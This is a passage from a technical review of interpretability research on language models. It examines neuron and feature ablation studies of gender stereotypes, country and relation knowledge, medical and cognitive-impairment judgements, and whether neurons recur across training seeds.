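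Low overlap can be misleading, however, when circuits differ in size. If a small circuit lies entirely inside one ten times as large, the two share only 10% of their combined connections. A second test avoids this problem by running one circuit on another's prompts. Circuits for gender words recovered an average of 77% of Llama's performance on gender-word prompts and 73% on pronoun prompts. The circuit for stereotypical gender words recovered all of the model's performance on the factual task of predicting "female" or "male" from a pronoun. Facts and stereotypes therefore depend on much of the same circuitry, and even gender-word and pronoun answers are less separate than the overlap figures suggest.

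### Removing the stereotype neurons

Veloso and Schütze next tested individual neurons, because other researchers had proposed removing "bias neurons" as a quick way to make a model fairer. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to stereotypical predictions of gender words, and set the top 10 or top 50 to zero. They chose the neurons using one set of prompts and measured the effect on held-out prompts.

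For each prompt, they compared the expected word with the opposite-gender word and a neutral alternative (for example, "she", "he" and "they"). The three figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares among these words, not probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The table gives the results for 50 neurons.

| Model and prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
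| Llama, stereotypical | 67.66% → 47.03% | 28.90% → 23.81% | 3.43% → 29.16% |
| Llama, factual | 91.49% → 79.86% | 7.17% → 12.38% | 1.33% → 7.77% |
| OLMo, stereotypical | 63.66% → 56.26% | 26.62% → 31.11% | 9.72% → 12.63% |
| OLMo, factual | 90.07% → 82.80% | 7.95% → 13.49% | 1.98% → 3.71% |

The ablation might seem fairly selective in Llama but not in OLMo. In Llama, the expected word lost 20.6 points on stereotypical prompts and 11.6 on factual ones. In OLMo, the two losses were almost equal, at 7.4 and 7.3 points.

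The results look less favourable when the two genders are compared. On factual prompts, the ablation reduced Llama's average share for the expected gender from 12.8 times its share for the opposite gender to 6.5 times. On stereotypical prompts, the ratio fell only from 2.3 to 2.0, because the expected word lost most of its share to the neutral word. In OLMo, the ratio fell by 46% on factual prompts and 24% on stereotypical ones. By this measure, removing neurons that the researchers had selected for stereotypes weakened the models' preference for the expected gender more on factual prompts than on stereotypical ones.

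Llama's first choice was originally the expected word on every factual prompt. With 50 neurons ablated, it still chose the expected word on 89.6% of them, but chose the wrong gender on 5.5%.

The shares cover only three words, so they can't show whether all three became less likely. A separate check suggests that they did. Veloso and Schütze collected OLMo's ten most likely next words for each prompt that called for a pronoun after a stereotyped subject. When they zeroed five neurons, the number of personal pronouns among these words fell from 308 to 130, and the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The neurons therefore help the model predict that a pronoun comes next, as well as choose between "she" and "he".

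### Random neurons and average values

Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed the expected word's share by no more than 0.02 points, so the effect of zeroing the target neurons is unlikely to come simply from losing 50 neurons. However, the random neurons may have been much less active on these prompts than the targets, which would make this a weak control.

Veloso and Schütze also tested neurons that ranked highly for stereotypical prompts but not for the other types. These were the obvious candidates for stereotype-specific neurons. Zeroing the top 50 in Llama raised the expected word's share by about 0.3 points on both kinds of prompt. Apparently, the neurons that did affect stereotypical predictions were the ones that also contributed to factual predictions. But the exclusively stereotypical neurons may have had little effect because they ranked lower to begin with.

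When the same 50 neurons were set to their average activations instead of zero, Llama's expected word lost 6.1 points on stereotypical prompts and 3.3 on factual ones, less than a third of the loss from zeroing. Much of the damage from zeroing therefore came from removing the neurons' usual output, not only the information they carried about the particular prompt.

In OLMo, averaging did far more damage than zeroing. The expected word lost 13.9 points on stereotypical prompts and 32.5 on factual ones, where it fell from 90.07% to 57.53%. This could happen if the average activation of some neurons favours one gender, because holding them at that average would push the model towards that gender whatever the prompt. Both operations impaired factual gender in both models, but by different amounts, so the size of the effect in the table depends on the operation as well as the neurons.

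### Why a bias benchmark would miss the damage

On a benchmark that contains only stereotypes, a model can score better by becoming less sure about gender. If a model gives "she" 70% and "he" 30% after a sentence about a nurse, a move to 50% each counts as an improvement, whether the model has stopped assuming that nurses are women or has become worse at choosing pronouns. Distinguishing the two requires a prompt that establishes gender, such as one about a sister. Kavuri and colleagues' test on sentence pairs about Indian society has the same weakness.

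StereoSet, a widely used benchmark, illustrates the problem. It offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated ending to each sentence. Zeroing the 50 neurons in OLMo lowered the share of the stereotypical ending from 65.55% to 61.42%. The share of the anti-stereotypical ending rose by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Someone who saw only these figures could report a modest success.

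DiFair, another benchmark, measures the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to masculine and feminine words in two kinds of sentences. The gap should be small in sentences that give no clue to anyone's gender and large in those that do.

| Model | Gap without gender clues | Gap with gender clues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.48 → 2.23 | 45.57 → 15.30 |
| OLMo | 9.63 → 4.78 | 48.26 → 26.74 |

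Ablating the neurons shrank both gaps by about two-thirds in Llama and about half in OLMo. It made the models less inclined to favour either gender, to nearly the same degree whether or not the sentence justified a preference. We would expect this if the neurons help turn evidence of gender from any source into a gendered word.

### Recognising a name and stereotyping a job

Shan and Mueller reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (December 2025), which tested whether a model could stop stereotyping professions and still recognise which group a name suggests. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight professions and had it label each item, for example as male or female. They used 400 names and 41 professions, and other versions of the task covered race or education.

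Instead of neurons, they removed sparse autoencoder features, setting them to zero at the end of each name or profession. They chose up to 100 features per layer in different ways. One method selected those with the largest estimated effect on the answer, and another selected those whose activity was most strongly correlated with a label. For names, they measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the model's labels were from an even split:

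bias = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / R(c))

P(c) is the share of answers with label c, and R(c) is the share under an even split. The bias is zero if the model labels a profession male and female equally often, and it grows as the labels become more one-sided.

The best result for gender came from removing features with a large effect on how the model labels names. This reduced the bias on professions by 6.1%, from 0.686 to 0.644, and slightly raised accuracy on names, from 87.3% to 88.0%. Removing features with a large effect on how it labels professions reduced the bias by 3.5% and left accuracy on names unchanged. Shan and Mueller conclude that the model's gender stereotypes are largely separate from its ability to recognise gender.

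The improvement is small, and most professions showed no change. The three largest reductions reported for gender were 0.59 for "cook", 0.54 for "CEO" and 0.54 for "supervisor". Averaged over 41 professions, these three would reduce the bias by about 0.041, close to the overall reduction of 0.042. The experiment therefore shows that a few stereotypes can change without harming name recognition, but nearly all of the measured bias remains.

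Removing the high-effect features for gender and professions also reduced the quality of the output, raising the perplexity of the model's answers by 70.5%, as measured with GPT-2 Large. The answers were short lists, so the increase mostly reflects untidy formatting, and the model still nearly always gave a valid label. But the increase suggests that the features also have other functions. Many of the features with the largest effects responded to formal or technical language rather than to explicit mentions of a group. When the researchers asked for the label before the item instead of after it, the same approach did little to reduce bias.

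Removing race features had larger effects and clearer trade-offs. Removing the high-effect features for names cut the bias on professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names from 94.9% to 92.9%. When Shan and Mueller instead removed the features most correlated with race on profession prompts, accuracy on names fell to 81.1% and the bias rose by 11.1%. Evidently, removing features that respond to a group does not always reduce stereotypes about it.

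### Whether the two studies disagree

Veloso and Schütze describe factual and stereotypical gender as severely entangled, while Shan and Mueller describe recognition and stereotyping as separable. These conclusions may not conflict, because the two studies tested different models and different kinds of factual knowledge. Recognising "Mary" as a female name is a different task from completing "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she". A model could lose some of its ability to choose the right pronoun and still sort names correctly.

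Shan and Mueller also measured the damage differently, using accuracy, which falls only when the model changes its answer. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 10 of Llama's neurons instead of 50, the model still preferred the expected word on 98.9% of factual prompts, although that word's average share had fallen by 1.4 points. Shan and Mueller's accuracy scores might not show a similar loss of confidence. Their intervention also had a smaller effect on bias, and a stronger one might have done more damage.

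Perhaps the most important difference is that one study removes neurons and the other removes directions. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, removing a neuron damages both "female" and "plural", but removing a direction can delete one and leave the other. Facts and stereotypes about gender could be arranged in the same way. Removing neurons would then damage both, even though removing the right directions could separate them, so both studies could be correct.

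An older method also uses this possibility. Limisiewicz and Mareček, in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, trained simple classifiers to find which parts of a model's vectors encode factual gender and which encode bias. They then filtered out the bias while preserving the factual signal, which reduced the bias of gender-neutral profession names. This supports the view that the two signals are at least partly distinct. To settle the matter, researchers would need to remove neurons and, separately, directions from the same model, match the two interventions by how much they reduce stereotyping, and compare the damage to the model's handling of names, nouns and pronouns.

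### One function or several

The evidence suggests that networks handle gender through several functions that share some parts. Remembering that "ragazzo" is masculine until an adjective appears is a grammatical task, and nouns for furniture require it too. Knowing that a sister is female depends on the noun's meaning. Associating nurses with women and recognising Mary as a woman's name both depend on patterns in the training text, although most people would consider the second association much more reliable.

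Veloso and Schütze used vocabulary projection to find the words that each neuron promotes or suppresses. One OLMo neuron promotes "she" and "her" and suppresses "he" and "his". Another promotes "Rob" and "Tim" and suppresses "Laura" and "Sarah", and ranks highly only when the model has to predict a name. Several of the Llama neurons they listed don't separate the genders. One promotes "his" and "himself" and suppresses "he", all of which are masculine. It seems to affect the grammatical form of the pronoun instead. It was listed because the researchers counted a neuron as interpretable if any gender-related word appeared among its ten most promoted or ten most suppressed words.

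A plausible explanation of the English results is that different kinds of evidence, such as "sister" and "nurse", feed into shared components that favour "she" over "he" or "female" over "male". That would explain why Veloso and Schütze found so much overlap between factual and stereotypical circuits, and why removing the shared neurons reduced both justified and unjustified preferences. It would also be consistent with Shan and Mueller's result, since an intervention closer to the evidence could weaken a stereotype before it reached the shared components. Neither study traced the whole path, so this remains a hypothesis.

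For a component labelled "female", a drop in the probability of "women" is compatible with almost any of these functions. A useful test would compare the component's effects on "she" and "female" after each of "sister", "nurse" and "Mary". If only the predictions after "nurse" changed, the component would be carrying a stereotype. If "she" became less likely after all three words but "female" did not, "pronoun" would be a better label than "female".

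## Places and health in other language models

Yordanov and colleagues also found slots for "New Zealand" and "mental" in the Prototype Transformer, and these have rough counterparts in other language models. Places suit ablation tests because a question such as "What is the capital of China?" has one right answer, so researchers can see what the model answers instead. Health is harder to test, partly because researchers use "health" to mean several things.

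### Removing China from a question

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped sparse autoencoder features into *modules*, some for countries and others for relations such as "capital city". They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and ready-made autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. They asked the model for the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and began each prompt with three solved examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima."

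They built the modules in four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and keep every feature that is among the five most active in its layer at any token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations rise and fall together across the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large text collection, along with any that have no links left.
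4. Treat each group of features that are still linked, directly or through others, as one module.

Two features that activate only at the word "China" have a correlation of 1, even if they represent different things. A module can therefore contain much of what the model computes from that word, such as the fact that China is in Asia.

Usually only two or three modules per prompt had much effect on the answer, and it was hard to tell what they represented. Automatic labels were unreliable; for example, no module from the prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. Deng and colleagues therefore ablated the candidates and chose those whose ablation changed the answer in the most fitting way. For each country, they kept the features that its modules shared across questions about its capital, currency and language.

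The table shows the model's five likeliest next tokens after "The capital city of China is".

| Ablated module | Likeliest next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | Beijing 97%, Be 0.38%, Peking 0.35%, Shanghai 0.23%, Xi 0.11% |
| China | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5%, Paris 6.1%, Berlin 5.0% |
| Capital city | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4%, Shanghai 5.0%, a 2.7% |

Without the China module, the model still predicts a capital, but the wrong one. "Beijing" drops out of the top five predictions, and its probability falls from 97% to at most 5%. When the capital module is removed instead, the model still predicts words connected with China but no longer singles out the capital.

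This example is a better illustration of the modules than a test of them, because Deng and colleagues chose the China module for having this kind of effect when removed. They would not have used a module with a different effect to represent China in the table.

In a more independent experiment, they then rephrased the questions without the solved examples, ablated the module for the country in the question, and amplified the module for another country. When they swapped China for Nigeria and asked for China's language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%, followed by "Yoruba". Across all country swaps, the model gave the substituted country's answer 96% of the time. Swapping only the most influential feature for each country worked 83% of the time, so the other features in a module also contribute.

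The country modules therefore carried usable information into a different prompt, which Quirke's representative attention heads could not do. This is stronger evidence that the Nigeria module is sufficient to produce Nigerian answers than that the model needs the China module, because a strong enough Nigeria signal might have produced those answers anyway.

A specificity test helps show whether the model needs these modules for a particular fact. When Deng and colleagues ablated the modules for one country and fact and asked the model about others, accuracy stayed at 100%. It also stayed at 100% on changing the forms of verbs, and fell to 93% on translating words. These results rule out the possibility that the model lost "Beijing" merely because the method replaces its activations with the autoencoders' imperfect reconstructions, since it could still answer other questions with those reconstructions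 in place. Ablating the verb modules was less specific, and cut accuracy on country facts to 73%.

Eight of the ten country modules begin in the first layer, while the modules for capitals, currencies and languages are concentrated in later layers. A module that begins so early may depend heavily on the word "China", which appeared in every question about the country. Asking about "the country where the Great Wall is" would help show whether the module represents the country or its name.

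### Removing 3,000 neurons

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, selected neurons by their activity instead of by the effect of removing them, and their results were much less even. They studied the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023. For each of 12 relations, they found the 3,000 neurons that best distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. They counted every output of the three matrices in each layer's feed-forward network as a neuron, which is a broader definition than usual. By that count, 3,000 neurons are 0.36% of the smaller model's total and 0.23% of the larger model's.

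One relation was the country in which a landmark lies, as in "Namba Station is in the country of?" Zeroing the 3,000 neurons selected for it reduced the larger model's accuracy to zero on landmarks not used in the selection, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Zeroing the selected neurons also badly damaged the model's performance on other relations that involve location, so the neurons were not specific to countries. The larger model could still answer the same questions in German, however. Removing the corresponding neurons from the smaller model made it slightly better at naming a landmark's continent, whereas the larger model became worse at this.

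Liu and colleagues then used the same method to find neurons for 11 categories of subject, including people, stars, superheroes and presidents. To keep the relation from influencing which neurons they selected, they used prompts whose endings could follow any subject, such as "Lincoln has a". They tested each set of 3,000 concept-specific neurons on 100 factual questions about its category.

Accuracy fell sharply for Pokémon, superheroes and stars. In the 13-billion-parameter model, though, it barely changed for people and rose for presidents. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects. Knowledge about a category may be spread over many more than 3,000 neurons, so that enough survives the ablation, or the neurons may hold knowledge about the category that the questions don't test. Every question about presidents required a date, and removing unrelated knowledge might even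 have made the dates easier to retrieve.

Their work on relations gives the first explanation some support. They collected 103 questions that the smaller model answered correctly with 1,000 relation neurons removed but not with 3,000 removed. When they removed only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model failed on 25 of these questions. Most of the failures therefore required removing both groups, as we would expect if the groups can partly replace each other.

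Common facts also seem harder to remove. Liu and colleagues counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared together in Dolma, an open text collection they used because Llama 2's training data is not public. Facts that survived the ablation generally appeared more often than those that did not. The difference was statistically significant for the larger model (p = 0.03) but not for the smaller one (p = 0.11).

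The second explanation is plausible but needs its own test. Questions about presidents' parties or birthplaces, for example, would show whether the removed neurons held information other than dates.

A third possibility is that the model doesn't need the category to answer the question. It can't give the capital of China without information about China, but it might retrieve the name of Tom Hanks's father from the words "Tom Hanks" and "father" without using the fact that Tom Hanks is a person. This may help explain why removing "China" had a clearer effect than removing "person", along with the difference in how the two studies chose what to remove.

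### Coordinates, grids and cultures

A model might represent where places are as well as which places they are. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict places' coordinates from Llama 2's internal vectors. To check that a probe hadn't just memorised which country each place belonged to, the study trained it without any places from one country, then tested it on those places. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error score rose from 0.071 to 0.164, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probe put the left-out countries in roughly the right position relative to others, but not in the right absolute position.

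*Language Models Represent Space and Time* then looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. The activity of these "space neurons" varied with the true location of cities, landmarks and other places. The paper treats their existence as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial information. Activity alone can't establish that, but an appendix also ablates such neurons. A convincing test would check that the model got worse at questions about location, such as which of two cities is further north, but not at other questions.

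*From Text to Space* (2025) tested a language model on navigating a simulated 5-by-5 grid rather than on real geography. In the model, 286 units tracked whether a move was correct, and these units were also more active on other spatial questions than on non-spatial ones. Yet silencing all 286 reduced the model's success rate on the grid only from 59% to 55%. The study suggests that spatial information is distributed widely through the model, probably in polysemantic neurons.

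Ablation has had clearer effects for cultures, which are broader than countries. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found neurons tied to individual cultures, and silencing them reduced a model's knowledge of the target culture and of related ones. The effect on related cultures suggests that some neurons respond to customs or regions that several countries share. The paper also found "culture-general" neurons. Silencing these in six models significantly lowered scores on cultural tests but had only a minor effect on tests of general language understanding, which makes it less likely that the ablation simply damaged the models overall.

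Language is a possible confound, because a text about Japan is more likely than most to be in Japanese. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by identifying language neurons and culture neurons separately, then zeroing each set, their overlap and random sets of the same size. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies models that also process images. It silences the neurons selected for one culture at a time and measures the effect on every culture in the test. Both checks would be useful for a country slot, which might respond to a language or a whole region rather than to the country itself.

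### Three meanings of "health"

In this research, "health" can refer to a word, a subject area or a judgement about a patient.

A component for the *word* responds to terms such as "mental" or "COVID-19" and may change the probability of nearby words, for instance by making "health" more likely after "mental". The Prototype Transformer's "mental" and COVID-19 slots may be components of this kind.

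A component for the *subject area* helps the model handle medical material. Removing it should make the model worse at answering a question about insulin, even if the question never mentions health. A component for a *judgement* affects what the model concludes about someone, such as whether a speaker has dementia.

None of these implies the others. A component could raise the probability of "health" after "mental" without helping on a medical exam. Neurons that store facts about dementia might not affect whether the model classifies a particular speaker as impaired.

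### Medical neurons or important neurons

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) ran medical articles through Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, including versions with further medical training, and ranked the neurons in each model by average activation. They then zeroed the highest-ranked neurons and tested the models on medical questions and writing tasks. Performance fell by 20% on average when they zeroed the top 1%, by 62.6% when they zeroed the top 5%, and by 93% when they zeroed all of them.

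These are relative changes, so a score of 75%, for example, would fall to 60%, 28% and about 5%. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so a model that scores around 5% is probably failing to produce usable answers. The averages also include writing tasks, which makes this conversion rough, but it suggests that the larger ablations did more than remove medical knowledge.

Tanwar and colleagues conclude that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information. Their selection method can't establish this, because a neuron can be highly active on medical text without being specific to it. Suppose neuron A's average activation is 5 on both medical articles and football reports, while neuron B's is 1 on medical articles and 0 on football reports. A ranks higher, although only B distinguishes the two subjects. A may respond to something found in both kinds of text, such as punctuation.

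The reported losses are all on medical tasks, and the study doesn't compare them with the effect of removing random neurons. So the ablation shows that the neurons are important for medical tasks, but not that they are specific to medicine. Comparing the original models with versions given further training doesn't show this either. The medical versions withstood the 1% ablation better than the originals, but so did versions trained to follow general instructions.

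To find medical neurons, a researcher could rank neurons by the difference between their activity on medical text and on other text. The researcher could then run a crossed test on medicine and another subject, such as history, with equally active neurons as a control.

Developers sometimes tell a model to answer as a medical student, a resident or a senior doctor. A crossed test has already undermined the narrower claim that each role makes the model use different medical neurons. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) selected the neurons whose activity changed most when they added a role to the prompt. They then measured accuracy on medical exam questions after silencing either that role's neurons or another role's. If the roles relied on separate neurons, accuracy should fall more when the role's own neurons are silenced.

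The two ablations had similar effects, so Liang and colleagues found no evidence of role-specific circuits. They conclude that the roles mainly affect the style of the answers. However, their selection method may have made separate circuits hard to find. It compares each role with a prompt that has no role, so a neuron that responds to any description of a doctor could rank highly for every role. Selecting neurons by the difference between two roles would better test whether the roles use separate circuits.

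### Judging whether a speaker is impaired

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied a judgement about a person and used much stronger controls. They tested eight open models that accept both speech and text. In the recordings, people describe the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing that is standard in clinical assessments. The models had to choose between "The speaker is cognitively healthy" and "The speaker is cognitively impaired". The impaired speakers had dementia.

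Five of the models were reliable enough for the next stage on at least one kind of input. The input was speech, a transcript, or both, and one version of the transcript included pauses and hesitations. That gave 12 combinations of model and input.

For each combination, Zhao and colleagues took 15 recordings of healthy speakers and 15 of impaired speakers, all of which the model had classified correctly and confidently. They calculated the percentage of positions at which each neuron was active in each group, then subtracted one percentage from the other. The neurons with the largest differences formed two sets, one more active for healthy speakers and one more active for impaired speakers. Each of the 24 sets across all combinations contained 0.5% of the neurons in the part of the model that processes text and produces answers.

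Zeroing a set should push decisions away from its class. If it contains neurons that are more active for healthy speakers, the model should judge more people impaired. Zhao and colleagues measured this shift both as a change in the average probability of "impaired" and as a change in its log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

They compared each set with 20 random sets that matched it in the number of neurons in each layer. Seven of the 24 sets passed, meaning they differed from the random sets on both measures and in the expected direction. Since the seven came from only three models, the finding isn't a general rule about how models make this decision.

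Where the effect appeared, it could be large. In the four strongest cases, ablation changed the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6 on average, compared with at most 0.17 for the random sets. A change of 1.6 multiplies the odds by about 5, which would raise a probability of 50% to 83%. A change of 2.6 multiplies them by about 13, which would raise it to 93%. In Kimi-Audio, ablating the "healthy" neurons reversed 88% of the correct judgements that a speaker was healthy, compared with 16% for random sets.

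For each of the eight strongest sets, Zhao and colleagues drew 20 more control sets, matched for activity as well as size and layer. Six of the eight still passed, including the four strongest. The researchers did not run this stricter test on the other 16 sets.

The researchers also asked the models to identify the speaker's gender. The four strongest sets of impairment neurons did not change those answers, while neurons selected for gender strongly affected them. This makes it unlikely that the impairment neurons affect every choice between two options.

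### Concentrated influence and distributed information

Zhao and colleagues argue that a component can control a decision without containing most of the information relevant to it, so these few neurons may not contain most of the model's information about impairment.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model gives two healthy speakers log-odds of −2 and −1 for impairment, and two impaired speakers log-odds of 0.5 and 2. It judges anyone above zero to be impaired, so all four judgements are correct. Now suppose an ablation adds 2.5 to every score:

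| Speaker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, first | −2 | 0.5 |
| Healthy, second | −1 | 1.5 |
| Impaired, first | 0.5 | 3 |
| Impaired, second | 2 | 4.5 |

The model now labels every speaker as impaired, but it still ranks them in the same order. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 2 would make all four labels correct again. The ablation has shifted the model's scores without affecting its ability to tell the two groups apart.

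Most of the real effect was a uniform shift in the speakers' scores. In the four strongest cases, adding one constant to every score accounted for 61% to 91% of the mean squared change. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the probability that a random impaired speaker would score higher than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. Ablation lowered this probability by 0.059 in one case and 0.040 in another, and left it almost unchanged in the other two. Ablating these neurons changed the order of the speakers somewhat more than ablating random neurons did, but it mainly had the same effect as moving the cutoff.

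The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise impairment from the neurons' activity, to find where the information was. On the same scale, where 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the models' own answers scored 0.67 to 0.84. Classifiers that used randomly chosen neurons did almost as well as those that used the selected neurons. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the transcripts scored 0.91, so training on labelled examples explains much of the advantage over the models' own answers.

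The selected neurons seemed more informative than random ones only when the classifier could use very few. Their average lead was 0.118 with eight neurons and 0.041 with 32, and it had mostly disappeared with 128 to 512. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so Zhao and colleagues treat the lead with few neurons as exploratory. Overall, many neurons carry information about impairment, but a few disproportionately influence the answer.

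Further tests suggest that these few neurons help the model answer the question more than they help it detect signs of impairment. For two of the three models, the researchers could ablate the neurons in only particular parts of the prompt. Ablation had the strongest effect at the question and answer options, which came after the recording or transcript. The effect was weaker when the options were labeled with numbers instead of letters. Ablating the neurons only at the final position, where the model gives its answer, had little effect, so their influence came earlier.

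Neurons that the researchers selected using only speech also changed decisions based only on transcripts, so they can't work only by detecting acoustic signs such as a hesitant voice. Three of the four strongest sets of neurons had a similar effect on a second collection of recordings. Decisions about people with milder impairment, whose data the researchers didn't use to select the neurons, generally moved in the same direction and by similar amounts.

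Zhao and colleagues caution that the neurons are not markers of disease and that their experiments don't validate any of the models for diagnosis. The selection used only recordings the models had classified correctly, so a neuron could be selected for tracking the model's decision instead of the speaker's condition. Differences in the recordings' length, silence and speaking rate also explained part of the contrast between the two groups.

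### Imitating a disorder

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) disrupted selected components of language models to imitate aphasia, a language impairment that can follow brain damage. They hope such models could help researchers test ideas about rehabilitation. This use of ablation differs from the others because a component whose removal makes a model's output seem aphasic doesn't have to respond to the word "aphasia", store facts about it or help to diagnose it.

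Nonsense from a damaged model can also be mistaken for a symptom of aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods produced repetitive noise, or text that human experts recognised as scrambled. Its own method uses a classifier to guide which attention heads it zeroes, then reduces the set of heads for as long as the classifier's score stays above 0.5. Because the classifier helps choose the heads, its score isn't independent evidence that the output resembles aphasia. Independent evidence requires a separate judgement, preferably from clinicians who don't know which texts came from patients.

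## Whether the same specialisation appears under other random seeds

Most of the components described so far come from a single trained model. With different starting weights, the slot that responds to New Zealand might have responded to something else, or the model might have spread the same information over several slots. To test whether a specialisation recurs, researchers train the same design again with a new seed and look for a counterpart. They need a way to recognise it, because a component's number has no meaning outside its own model.

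### Why component numbers don't carry over

Suppose neuron 1 in a layer responds to female words and neuron 2 to plural words. If the two swap places, each keeping its input weights and output vector, the model makes exactly the same predictions, because the layer adds up its neurons' outputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter. But the neuron that responds to female words is now neuron 2. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, cite this *permutation symmetry* as one reason why comparing two training runs is hard. Nothing in training favours one order over another, so the random starting weights determine which neuron comes to respond to which words.

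Slots have the same symmetry. In the Prototype Transformer's equations, each slot k has only two learned quantities of its own, its prototype P(k) and its decay β(k), and the softmax and the final sum both run over all the slots. Swapping two slots' prototypes and decays therefore doesn't change the layer's output. The 32 slots in a layer can be arranged in 32! equivalent orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵.

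Layers, unlike the slots within them, can't simply change places, because layer 7 works on what layer 6 has produced. In "layer 7, slot 29", only the layer number is therefore a guide to where to look in another model.

### Matching neurons by their activity

One solution is to run the same text through both models and look for neurons that rise and fall together. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their seed, using 100 million tokens of text. For neuron i in one model and neuron j in another, they calculated the correlation

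ρ(i,j) = average of [(a(i) − μ(i)) × (a(j) − μ(j))] / (σ(i) × σ(j))

where a is a neuron's activation at a token, μ is its mean over all the tokens and σ is its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations are perfectly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For each neuron in the first model, Gurnee and colleagues kept the highest correlation with any neuron in the other model.

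The best of many thousands of candidates can look good even when no real counterpart exists. They therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons in place of the neurons themselves, and subtracted the result:

excess(i) = average over the other models of [highest ρ with a neuron − highest ρ with a mixture]

If a neuron's best matches in the four other models average 0.75 and the best mixtures average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron *universal* if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

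By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) are universal. The share was nearly the same in Pythia-160M, a small open model, but was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

The low percentages count only neurons that match a single neuron in another model, so the models can have more in common than these figures suggest. Suppose one model has a neuron for "female", while another uses the two-neuron code described earlier. Each of those two neurons would correlate imperfectly with the original, and the right combination of them would match it better than either alone. The original neuron would therefore fail the test, even though both models represent the concept equally well.

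If a neuron had a counterpart in one other model, it usually had one in all four. For the universal neurons, the best match among the four models scored on average only about 0.1 higher than the worst. Counterparts tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

The most common universal neurons respond to one particular word or part of a word. Some respond to a letter of the alphabet, and Gurnee and colleagues found at least one such neuron for 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond to plurals, to a token's position in the text, or to whether the previous token contained a comma. A smaller group responds to concepts more like those in this report. In GPT-2 medium, some universal neurons are most active on places in Canada, Japan or Latin America, and another is active in medical texts such as research abstracts. So an individual neuron's specialisation in a region or subject area can recur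 under another seed, even if most neurons' specialisations don't.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a similarity between the five GPT-2 medium models that didn't depend on matching individual neurons. In all five, neurons that promote a coherent set of words, such as years, became more common after the middle layers, and neurons that suppress such a set predominated in the last few layers. The models therefore divide these functions between layers in a similar way, although most of their neurons have no individual counterpart in the other models.

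### Removing universal neurons

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same measure to five versions of GPT-2 small at three points in training, and tested whether the models need their universal neurons. They compared one model with each of the others separately, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons that counted as universal grew slightly during training, but it depended far more on the threshold:

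| Minimum excess correlation | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers the figure was above 90%.

Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing non-universal neurons had very little effect. Nandan and colleagues take this as evidence that universal neurons are core components of what the models have learned. Their control is hard to interpret because they describe it as removing all non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the neurons in the model. A model seems unlikely to lose that many with almost no effect, so the control group was probably much smaller.

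A control group with the same number of neurons might still not be a fair match. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so zeroing them can remove more of a layer's output than zeroing as many other neurons.

The damage was greatest in the first layer, where many universal neurons respond to individual words. Removing them may make it harder for the rest of the network to identify the input words. The experiment measured the effect on predictions in general, so it did not test whether a model needs its Japan neuron to predict "Tokyo".

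### Matching attention heads by their attention patterns

The weights that an attention head assigns within a text form a table with one row per token, and tables from different models are directly comparable as long as the text is the same. Bali and colleagues used this to measure how consistently heads recur. If A(h) is the table for head h, written out as one long vector, then

s(h,h′) = average over prompts of cos(A(h), A(h′))

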